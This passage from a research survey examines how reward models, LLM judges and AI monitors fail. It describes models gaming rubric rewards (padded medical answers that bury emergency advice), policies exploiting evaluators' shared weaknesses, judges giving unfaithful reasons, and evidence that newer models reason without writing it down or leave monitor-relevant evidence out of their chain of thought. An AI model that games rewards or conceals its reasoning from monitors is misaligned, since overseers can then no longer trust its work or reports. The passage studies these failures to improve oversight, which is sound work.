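Scalar reward models output scores without reasons, so researchers can't use any of these methods on them. A common alternative is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, usually by averaging. If one model gives a high score because of an irrelevant feature, the others may not.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they turned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the 25 were about equally accurate. For the largest models on a summarisation task, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

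This is the same underspecification found in classifiers, and it became visible when the reward models were used. Two reward models that came from different original models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries or chat replies was best. Training a language model to score well on one of them made the two reward models' rankings diverge further.

Ensembles of reward models did better than a single one. Another AI model preferred the selected summaries to the starting model's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model selected them, 87.3% when an ensemble built from one original model did, and 90% when an ensemble built from five did. Differences introduced early in training were therefore more useful than those introduced at the end.

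But averaging the scores of an ensemble didn't help when every member rewarded the same irrelevant feature, as happened in three tasks. After training for helpfulness, about half of the replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries. Training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed many of the numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

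Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this mathematically. Suppose *J* reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*).

Averaging five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.6σ². Adding more models can never reduce it below 0.5σ², because the shared part of the error remains. In one test, four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

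Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal a bias that all its members share. If every member adds two points for a list, their scores are the same as if lists really made answers two points better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an answer key or a human review.

Choosing from more answers makes the problem worse because a larger set is more likely to contain one that exploits an error. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit on how much the winning score overstates quality, apart from any fixed bias. This limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers, so going from 4 answers to 32 raises it by 58%.

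They also tested ensembles of up to five reward models on school mathematics problems, choosing the best of 32 answers. The five together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models on average, and overstated quality less. None of the more complicated ways of combining the scores was clearly better than a simple average at finding correct answers. The model writing the answers solved only 3% of problems, so the size of the benefit could be quite different with a stronger one.

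Choosing among finished answers is also less likely to exploit a reward model's errors than training, which can keep searching for features that score well. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from training carry over to the true reward if the reward model is close enough to it, and uses this to explain why averaging scores helps. But averaging brings the scores closer to the true reward only if their errors cancel. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on the combined judgements of several evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell. The model had apparently learned to exploit a weakness the evaluators shared.

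### Earning reward from easy criteria

Developers can also make the reasons for a reward explicit by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria that an answer meets. The total can favour the wrong answer even when each criterion is a good reason to prefer an answer.

Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, including sending the patient to hospital and reminding them to drink water. An answer that doesn't send the patient to hospital loses a tenth of the reward, but can make up for it by including the reminder. Mentioning water is easier than recognising an emergency, so training can readily raise the score by teaching the model to add the reminder.

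*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions using such a reward. The model's score on detailed rubrics of the same kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which tested whether the answer was appropriate for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, the advice to call emergency services first appeared more than 2,000 characters into the answer.

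Language models judged the answers against the physicians' criteria, so a quirk of one judge could have affected the result. But when two judges from different developers compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of cases.

The researchers found the weakness before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same change as a harmless paraphrase made. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its key recommendation if it also named a relevant item.

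Length alone didn't explain the decline. Training with a lower length limit made answers 42% shorter but left the appropriateness score at 27.1. Changing how the judge combined the criteria helped more. The score rose to 34.9 when the researchers grouped the criteria without rewording them and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group. Rewriting each group as a single standard, with a condition that would void it, such as delaying urgent care, raised the score to 36.8.

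That was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The judge still added up the groups' scores, so an answer could make up for failing one group by satisfying another. The trained model's answers were also about three times as long as before. The harm also depended on the task. With the ordinary weighted sum, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

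## Whether a stated reason is the one that decided the verdict

A reward model, judge or monitor can write a convincing reason that did not influence its verdict. Two overseers may therefore give different reasons even though the same feature decided both verdicts, or give the same reason even though different features did.

Suppose monitors A and B both flag the payment change because the file has "payment" in its name. A then writes that refunds have no upper limit, and B writes that the code logs card numbers. Both would have flagged the file without these objections, so B's flag adds almost no evidence to A's. On the earlier figures, the probability that the change is bad stays near 47% instead of rising to 88%.

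Suppose both monitors write that refunds have no upper limit. A flagged the change because of what it read in the refund code. B flagged it because the agent had deleted several tests, and B's note is just the most common complaint about payment code. The two flags together are a fairly strong sign of trouble because they rest on separate evidence, but B's note doesn't confirm A's diagnosis. If the agent adds a limit and resubmits, A will pass the change and B will flag it again.

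An engineer can't distinguish these cases from the notes alone, but can rename the file or restore the tests and run both monitors again. Most experiments of this kind on language models follow two papers from 2023. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al.) showed that features of a prompt could bias a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al.) altered a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), for example by inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed.

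Later models did little better. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues (2025) that when reasoning models used a planted hint, they disclosed it less than 20% of the time. Walden and Wanner (2026) found that models would deny relying on a hint even when asked directly.

### Removing a cited feature

The most direct test is to delete a feature that the overseer cited and ask for its verdict again.

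Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, applied this test to six language models, using 150 medical exam questions. Each model chose one of five answers and listed the clinical concepts behind its choice. The researchers then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and calculated

causal faithfulness = cited concepts whose removal changes the answer / all cited concepts.

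One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone, and cited DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the small jaw and cleft palate from the question, but changed when they removed the heart defect. Three of its five concepts passed the test, for a score of 0.60.

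Across all six models, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. Correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones (0.212 versus 0.398). Scores also tended to be lower on questions that a model answered more consistently (correlation −0.47).

The researchers also compared the models with one another. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.088. Jaccard overlap is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists, so two lists of five with one concept in common score 1/9, or 0.11. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models that agree on an answer but share few concepts don't necessarily corroborate each other.

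That may be true, but the low overlap between models doesn't show that they reason differently. When the researchers asked a single model the same question ten times, its lists overlapped by only 0.03 to 0.14, depending on the model. The average was about 0.07, which is about the same as the overlap between two different models.

The 23.3% is also hard to interpret. It may be too low because, as with classifiers, deleting one of several sufficient clues can leave the verdict unchanged. For example, the newborn's heart defect may be enough to suggest DiGeorge syndrome without the jaw and palate, even if the model used those too. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that deletion can leave redundant clues in place.

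Redundant clues may also explain why correct answers scored lower. Models probably do best on questions where many clues point the same way, and removing one clue matters least on those questions. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models use shortcuts on easy questions, but redundant clues would produce the same pattern.

On the other hand, the 23.3% may be too high, because models sometimes change their answers for no good reason. The study's own figures show how often:

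| Model | Answer differed when asked again | Answer changed after rewording | Answer changed after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 51% | 28% |

For three of the six models, removing a cited concept changed the answer no more often than a rewording meant to keep every clinical detail. Bolla and colleagues describe no control for random changes in the answer, so their score probably counts some of them as causal. In the newborn case, they count "DiGeorge syndrome" as causal, although the case as printed never mentions it, so there was apparently nothing to delete. Random changes would also raise the scores of unstable answers, which fits the negative correlation with consistency. If models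 are less sure of their wrong answers, random changes would also help explain the gap between correct and incorrect ones.

The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a cited concept was necessary for the answer, but it doesn't show that the other 77% of concepts had no influence. A better test would first ask the unchanged question several times, to measure how often the answer changes by itself, and then remove clues both one at a time and in groups. If the answer stays the same when either the heart defect or the facial features are removed alone, but changes when both are removed, the model was probably using both.

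### Adding an irrelevant label

Researchers can test an overseer's stated reasons by removing features. To find unstated reasons, they can add something that should make no difference and check whether the verdict or the explanation changes.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did this with five small LLM judges, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The judges compared two summaries of a document and explained their choice. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was much better than the other. The researchers then labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older summarising software.

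Without labels, Mistral preferred the first summary in 550 of 1,000 pairs. When the first summary carried the language-model label, Mistral preferred it all 1,000 times, as did two of the other judges. Labels designed to look credible but carry no information had nearly as much effect on these three. The summaries hadn't changed, so no merit a judge cited in the first one can explain the shift.

It is less clear whether the judges were responding to what the labels meant. When the researchers swapped the labels, all five judges still mostly preferred the first summary, and the study's text contradicts its tables about which side the swapped labels favoured. Perhaps any label, whatever its meaning, pushed most of these judges towards the first summary. They would then still be influenced by an irrelevant cue, but not by a preference for language models.

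In another test, the judges reached a verdict while seeing the swapped labels and then learned the correct ones. They changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts, although they had learned nothing new about the text.

Tapwal and colleagues also looked at cases where the labels left the verdict unchanged, to see whether the explanation moved by itself. By their measure, about 43% of Mistral's explanations leaned towards the wording of the label, compared with 10% or fewer for three of the other judges. They also report that the explanations were almost completely rewritten, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 from the originals. This figure is probably wrong. The formula is

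distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2,

which gives about 0.5 for two unrelated texts. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should be closer than that. When the researchers instead padded one summary with redundant sentences, the same measure gave a more believable 0.14 to 0.18.

In a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It then scores the summaries from those notes alone before giving a verdict. With this procedure, judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts after learning the correct labels.

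Part of the improvement might come from calling more ties, which is the right verdict for most of these pairs. Two people who checked a sample of 100 called 94 and 92 of them ties. But judges that considered the same four criteria without committing to evidence first also called many ties until they saw labels. Under that procedure, the judge Gemma 2 9B called 840 of 1,000 pairs ties without labels and only 215 with them. Under Proof-Before-Preference, it called 937 and 925. Asking for reasons under set headings was not enough to keep labels from changing the verdicts, and committing to evidence first seems to have made the difference. The study covers only summaries and small models and gives no confidence intervals, so developers would need to repeat the test on the judges they use.

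Two overseers often see the same labels, so both may prefer an answer because of the name attached to it, even if one praises its accuracy and the other its fluency. Running both again with the name hidden would show whether they still agree.

### Checking whether the verdict came first

An overseer that gives its verdict before its reason can't have used the written reason to reach that verdict. Even an overseer that writes its reasoning first may have settled on a verdict before it started writing.

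In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested for this in five models with up to 9 billion parameters, using four kinds of yes-or-no question. They first replaced the model's written reasoning with an ellipsis, much as Lanham and colleagues had done. The answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

They then looked for the answer inside the model. Just before the model began to reason, they recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. From 500 practice questions per task, they calculated

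*w* = average activations before a "yes" − average activations before a "no".

On new questions, they predicted the model's answer from how closely its activations pointed in the direction *w*. On the three tasks about anachronisms, social behaviour and sport, the AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 cases. On the fourth, logical deduction, it was between 0.69 and 0.88.

Logical deduction was also the task where written reasoning helped most. It raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, but made almost no difference to that model's accuracy on anachronisms. The models seem to have settled the easier questions before writing and worked out more of the harder ones as they wrote. An overseer's written reasoning is therefore probably more informative on cases it couldn't judge immediately.

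Being able to predict an answer doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect on it, since a model could initially favor the correct answer and then reach it by reasoning. Cox and colleagues therefore added multiples of *w* to the activations while the model was writing, to push it towards the opposite answer. This changed answers more often than equally large pushes in random directions. Some models then invented facts to support the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player, which made a false sentence about him seem plausible. In other cases, the model stated true facts and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

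The push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly rather than through an earlier commitment. The early answers were also not always fixed. When the researchers substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The method also had little success changing the answers of a reasoning model, which is trained to deliberate at length.

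These tests require running the model again, which an auditor with only saved transcripts can't do. Santano instead checks whether the written reasoning leads to the answer. An LLM judge looked for problems such as an answer that contradicted the reasoning's conclusion, and found them in up to 26% of transcripts, depending on the model and the test.

A transcript that passes this check may still be unfaithful. A failure is more informative than a pass, provided the auditor has the full reasoning. The 26% figure is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Santano had only a summary of its reasoning, so some of the missing steps may have been in the full version.

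### How informative visible reasoning is now

Monitors that read an agent's chain of thought depend on it containing useful information. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* described monitoring chains of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had difficulty controlling what they wrote there and presented this as reassuring.

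The evidence since then is less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. On 2 December 2026, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

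One of these properties is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote out no working and still solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found a similar figure on a broader set of tasks, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

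AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they omit things in ordinary use. But The Stack quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra as describing shorter reasoning that often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs.

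OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that this will continue. Better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and some changes to architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can do, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

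Most of this research concerns the models under supervision, but developers use the same models as monitors and judges. A programmer might need five minutes to notice that the code sets no upper limit on refunds. If Astra's results in mathematics carry over to code, a judge that capable could reach its verdict before writing a word. Its note might still be accurate, but a reader could no longer assume that the judge needed the steps it describes to decide.

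Removing features and adding labels would still work as tests of such a judge, because both can compare verdicts without relying on what the judge writes. Even a model like Astra probably has to write down much of its working on a case that would take an expert several hours.

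## Cases where several different reasons are legitimate

The studies of software vulnerabilities could count wrong reasons because each flaw had a documented cause. Many other tasks have no documented correct reason. Two moderators can remove the same comment, or two teachers can prefer the same essay, for different but equally legitimate reasons. On such tasks, a difference in reasons doesn't mean anyone made a mistake, but it may still predict where two overseers will disagree later.

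### People who choose the same label for different reasons

Researchers have studied this closely in natural language inference, the task behind the HANS test. Annotators label whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) collected labels and explanations from 48 people, with at least ten responses for each of 122 sentence pairs. For 16 pairs (13%), annotators chose the same label for very different reasons.

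In one pair, a speaker complains of being sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators called this a contradiction for different reasons. One assumed both sentences were about the same season, which can't be both winter and summer. The other inferred that someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer.

In another pair, the first sentence says that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the second says that this view has won him a very large following among pundits. Two annotators chose neutral, one because "most pundits" might mean two out of three, and the other because they doubted that air strikes were the reason for the following. Both objections can be true at once, unlike the two readings of the winter sentences, although the text allows either reading.

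The researchers chose 110 of the 122 pairs because people had already disagreed about their labels, so the 13% doesn't estimate how often this happens with ordinary sentences. Carelessness seems to explain little of the variation, since the explanations revealed a misreading in only six of more than 1,400 responses. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) reports that annotators could choose several labels if they were unsure, but gave only one in 83% of responses, so most had a clear view even though their views differed.

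*LITEX* (2025) sorts such explanations into eight kinds. Six rely on the text, for example on grammar, word meaning or something the first sentence doesn't mention, and two rely on knowledge of the world. Among 1,002 sentence pairs with three explanations each, 61.2% received more than one kind of reason for the same label. In one example, two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that people don't wear a tank top in Alaska.

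The 61.2% is much higher than the 13% partly because the researchers counted any difference in the kind of reason, while Jiang and colleagues looked for very different explanations. The annotators were also explaining a label that someone else had chosen, so the figure is better evidence of how many kinds of reason can support a label than of how people arrive at one.

Riedler and colleagues, whose annotators judged a caption and later its photograph, give an example of each combination of label and reason:

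| Label | Reason | Pairs of explanations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 234 | Neutral both times, because nothing indicates the girl's age |
| Same | Different | 157 | Contradiction both times, first because the girl is playing and not learning a new program, then because her parents aren't in the photograph |
| Different | Same | 14 | Neutral, then contradiction, both times because nothing establishes that the scene is in Colorado |
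| Different | Different | 414 | Neutral because a balloon ride might be a city tour, then contradiction because the annotator decides it isn't one |

The remaining 31 pairs were too vague to sort. When the label changed, the reason nearly always changed too, but an unchanged label was a much less reliable sign that the reason had stayed the same.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, found a similar asymmetry between people. Annotators who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label, but those who chose the same label often gave different kinds of reason. Even when all four annotators agreed on the label, two of them gave the same kind of reason only 62% of the time in one dataset and 76% in another. Part of the asymmetry comes from how the categories are defined. Annotators who object that the first sentence doesn't mention something will mostly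 choose "neutral", because that is what the label means.

The annotators also tended to favour different kinds of reasons. One drew on norms and likely causes in 54% of their explanations, while another did so in 16%, although both had labelled largely the same sentences. Two such annotators can agree for a long time and then disagree on a case where the text and common experience support different labels.

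### Separating variety from error

If several reasons can be good, researchers need a way to identify the bad ones without a single correct answer. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a two-round method. In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote one sentence to justify each label, which produced 1,933 label-explanation combinations. Two months later, according to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), the same annotators reviewed the pooled combinations without knowing who had written them. They judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label (*Fine-Grained Perspectives*, 2026).

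An annotator who chose the label "contradiction" can accept that someone else's case for "neutral" is reasonable. If even the person who wrote an explanation later rejects it, it was probably a mistake. The method suits overseers because they can assess one another's reasons without having to share them. However, reviewers who all miss the same problem will approve the same bad reason. This risk is greater with language models than with people if the models reason more alike.

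### Moral judgements

A study of moral judgement suggests that they do. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 short cases from ETHICS, an existing set of moral questions. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, as did seven language models. The three most capable models, which the researchers call frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of cases.

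In the 100 cases about everyday conduct, judges who found an action wrong chose one or more of ten principles as reasons, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises or showing respect. In another 100 cases, someone gave an excuse for not doing a duty, and judges who saw a moral issue could choose from the same principles. The researchers compared these choices by Jaccard overlap, which they also used for the lists of clinical concepts.

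| Pair compared | Everyday conduct | Excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.420 | 0.265 |
| Two frontier models | 0.687 | 0.478 |
| Two open models | 0.566 | 0.297 |
| A person and a model | 0.350 | 0.235 |

Machidon and colleagues emphasise the last row, because the models reached human verdicts while often citing other principles. But people also differed among themselves. In the everyday cases, the overlap between a model's principles and a person's was about five-sixths of the overlap between two people's. In the cases about excuses, it was nearly nine-tenths. The distinctive finding is how similar the frontier models were to one another, although three companies developed them. Shared ancestry can't be the whole explanation, because the four open models overlapped less even though they all belong to the Gemma family or derive from it.

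Some of this similarity may come from the models being more consistent, rather than from a narrower moral outlook. People get tired and may choose a different principle on another day, and the study doesn't describe a repeat test that would measure this. However, some differences between the models and people went in a consistent direction. In the everyday cases, the frontier models chose respect 25.7% of the time and people chose it 18.4% of the time, while people chose honesty and promise-keeping more often than the models did. In the cases about excuses, people chose promise-keeping most often (26.9%), and the models chose it far less. Random variation wouldn't produce that pattern, but the preferences of five annotators with similar Central European backgrounds might.

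In one case, a driver who is asked about paying at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the toll, but all the models classified it as morally wrong. Both reasons are true, since theft is wrong and a thief still owes the toll.

The models' reason is harder to justify in a second case, where someone declines to walk the dog because they walked it yesterday. All three people again chose "irrelevant", but several models chose "morally wrong", although there is nothing wrong with having walked a dog. Machidon and colleagues think the models respond to the moral tone of a situation and overlook the relation between the duty and the excuse. The models may instead have taken "morally wrong" to mean that neglecting the duty is wrong, which would fit almost any bad excuse. The category's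 wording would then explain part of the difference between the models' answers and the people's.

In some cases, the verdicts also differed. A seller claims to deserve a customer's recommendation for selling him a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable because a good deed deserves one in return. The frontier models rejected it, apparently because they required a more formal entitlement. A test that counted only verdicts would record a disagreement in this case but none in the toll booth case.

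### Seeing the same things and weighing them differently

Two judges can also notice the same merits and faults in a pair of answers but care about them to different degrees. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two steps, which they call perception and prioritisation. They gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of answers and asked which answer was better overall. In separate requests, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail, warmth and factual accuracy. They repeated each attribute question with the answers in the opposite order and kept only the responses that stayed the same.

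After the researchers excluded two judges that mostly chose whichever answer came second, pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they preferred the same answer overall, and on 85.9% when they preferred different answers. In one case about home workouts, 8 of the 19 judges preferred answer A and 11 preferred answer B. Yet all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent response found A more insightful.

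The 85.9% probably overstates how alike the judges' perceptions are. Keeping only consistent responses removes many of the difficult comparisons, and when two judges preferred different answers, it left just 22% of the possible comparisons. With a single reading of each attribute and no filter, agreement in those cases fell to 69.5%, and agreement across all cases was no higher than agreement on the overall verdict.

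Agreement was also lower on several very important attributes. When two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and on which had the more correct final answer 66.0% of the time. If one judge says answer A is more accurate and another says B is, at least one of them is wrong, so these differences aren't legitimate variety.

To estimate priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula to each judge's verdicts:

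probability of choosing answer A = σ(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇).

Each *d* is 1 if the judge found more of that attribute in answer A, −1 if it found more in answer B, and 0 if it gave no consistent response. Each *w* is the weight of that attribute, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The formula predicted about 82% of the judges' verdicts.

Between pairs of judges, the weights had an average correlation of 0.61. If all the judges had shared one set of weights, errors in the estimates would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.94. The correlation was 0.58 when the researchers fitted every judge's verdicts to one common set of attribute readings, so differences in how the judges read the attributes can't account for the gap. Gemma-4-31B, for example, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B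 gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

These weights come from verdicts, so they don't depend on a judge describing its reasons honestly. But they are only correlations, and a judge that favours long answers may appear to value detail because long answers usually have more of it.

The study also doesn't establish that priorities cause most disagreements. When two judges agreed on every attribute the researchers could compare, and there were at least 20 of them, the judges still preferred different answers 14.5% of the time. With at least 40 attributes, the figure was 7.5%, so some of the 14.5% may come from differences in perception that the comparison missed. In another test, the researchers replaced a judge's attribute readings, and the formula's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Replacing the weights lowered it only to 80%. Cao and colleagues warn that the two changes weren't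 equal in size, but the result doesn't support the idea that perception hardly matters.

### How different weights stay hidden

Suppose two judges compare versions of a change to the online shop's payment code. They always agree on which version is safer and which is easier to read. Judge A gives safety a weight of 3 and readability a weight of 1, while judge B does the reverse. A positive weighted total means the judge prefers version X.

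| | Safer version | More readable version | Judge A's total | Judge B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | X | X | 3 + 1 = 4, so X | 1 + 3 = 4, so X |
| Second comparison | X | Y | 3 − 1 = 2, so X | 1 − 3 = −2, so Y |

In the first comparison, the judges choose the same version with the same total. Judge A would mainly cite its safety and judge B its readability, and both would be right. In the second, they still see the code exactly the same way but choose different versions.

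How often the judges agree depends entirely on the cases. If the safer version is also the more readable one in 95% of a developer's test cases, the judges agree on 95% of them, and the developer might well treat them as interchangeable. If a new coding agent writes safe but convoluted code, so that safety and readability conflict in 40% of comparisons, agreement falls to 60% even though the judges haven't changed.

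### Requiring one reason, or ignoring reasons

A developer could try to prevent such surprises by accepting a verdict only when both judges give the same reason, but this would reject the verdict in the first comparison, even though version X is better in both respects. Training judges towards a single reference reason has a similar drawback. In the sentence about Stephanopoulos, it might reward the annotator who questioned the size of his following and penalise the one who questioned its cause. This training would probably also make judges more alike, and the frontier models in the moral study already overlapped far more than people did.

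Looking only at verdicts has the opposite problem. In the first comparison, the only sign that the judges will later disagree is that judge A cites safety and judge B cites readability. A developer who noticed this could test the judges, before using them, on cases where safety and readability conflict. The verdicts would show which one each judge prioritizes, even if the judges' explanations were unfaithful.

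Somebody then has to decide which priorities suit the task. Preferring readable code is reasonable when both versions are safe, but in a payment system judge B's weighting would be a fault, even though it identifies everything correctly. Likewise, putting empathy above correctness may be sensible when comforting someone, but not when recommending a dose of medicine.

Human and benchmark preferences also conflict, so they don't settle the matter. Cao and colleagues found that the wordier answer was the preferred one 79% of the time in one dataset and only 27% in another. When they kept each judge's attribute readings and fitted new weights to each dataset, average agreement with the dataset's preferences rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Much of the gain came from one dataset with unusually obvious differences in style, but without it the average still rose by 4 percentage points. A developer can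 therefore adjust a judge's priorities without retraining it, once someone has chosen the standard it should meet.

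## Measuring whether two reasons agree

A developer who reads two overseers' explanations can see that one cites safety and the other readability. Doing this by hand for thousands of cases is impractical, so researchers use software to compare the reasons, and whether they count as agreeing depends a good deal on the method. Methods range from those that need only a label from each overseer to more demanding ones that need repeated runs on edited versions of each case.

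### Categories and lists

The simplest approach is to have each overseer choose its main reason from a fixed list, such as "missing limit", "data leak" or "missing login". Cohen's kappa then measures agreement on the reasons as it does for verdicts.

Kappa can be low even with nearly perfect raw agreement when one category is much more common than the others. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had language models repeatedly check whether AI-written career texts followed their instructions. For one instruction, the repeated verdicts agreed 99.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two sets of ratings, was 0.523. Shergadwala considers the low figure a statistical artefact and prefers Gwet's AC1, which assumes less agreement by chance and gave 0.996.

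AC1 can be misleading for monitors. In the earlier example, the broken monitor B passes everything and agrees with A on 90 of 100 changes, but kappa is 0. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of flags, here 5% (10% for A and none for B). That gives 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095), or 0.89. Kappa is the better guide here because the rare flags are the cases that matter.

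Agreement can also rise because overseers stop using some categories. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), six LLM judges scored AI agents' use of software tools. Pairs of judges agreed on 79.1% of scores when they had reference answers and 92.6% when they didn't. *AgentJudgeBench* attributes the increase to a prompt that pushed the judges towards a narrower range of verdicts. Kappa rose too, from 0.419 to 0.559, so correcting for chance didn't remove the effect.

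Overseers often have several reasons, and a list can hold them all. Suppose both monitors flag the change to the online shop's payment system and give three reasons each:

| Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|
| Refunds have no upper limit | Refunds have no upper limit |
| The agent deleted two tests | The code logs card numbers |
| The code contains a password | Anyone can request a refund without logging in |

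The lists share one of their five distinct reasons, so their Jaccard overlap is 1/5, or 0.20. Whether that is high depends on how many reasons the monitors could have given. If each monitor picked three at random from ten possible reasons, the average overlap would also be 0.20. With a hundred possible reasons, it would be about 0.02.

Jaccard overlap also needs a rule for when two entries are the same. If monitor B had written "refunds are unbounded" and the software required identical wording, the overlap would be zero. Extra reasons also lower the overlap. If B gave all three of A's reasons and seven more, the overlap would be only 0.30. Rationale consistency, the measure used earlier for reward models, avoids some of these problems by fixing the length of the list and giving partial credit for similar reasons.

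### Similar wording and opposite meaning

For reasons in free text, researchers can use embedding software, as Wawer and Chudziak did. It measures how closely the two texts' lists of numbers, or vectors, point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|).

Vectors that point in the same direction score 1. Rewordings usually score high, so this method would probably match "refunds are unbounded" with "refunds have no upper limit".

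Embedding similarity may also match "refunds have an upper limit" with "refunds have no upper limit". In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 with a version that added the words "very well", and 0.98 with a version that negated it. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" may score as similar. Researchers are trying to train better embeddings, but *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes negation as a continuing problem.

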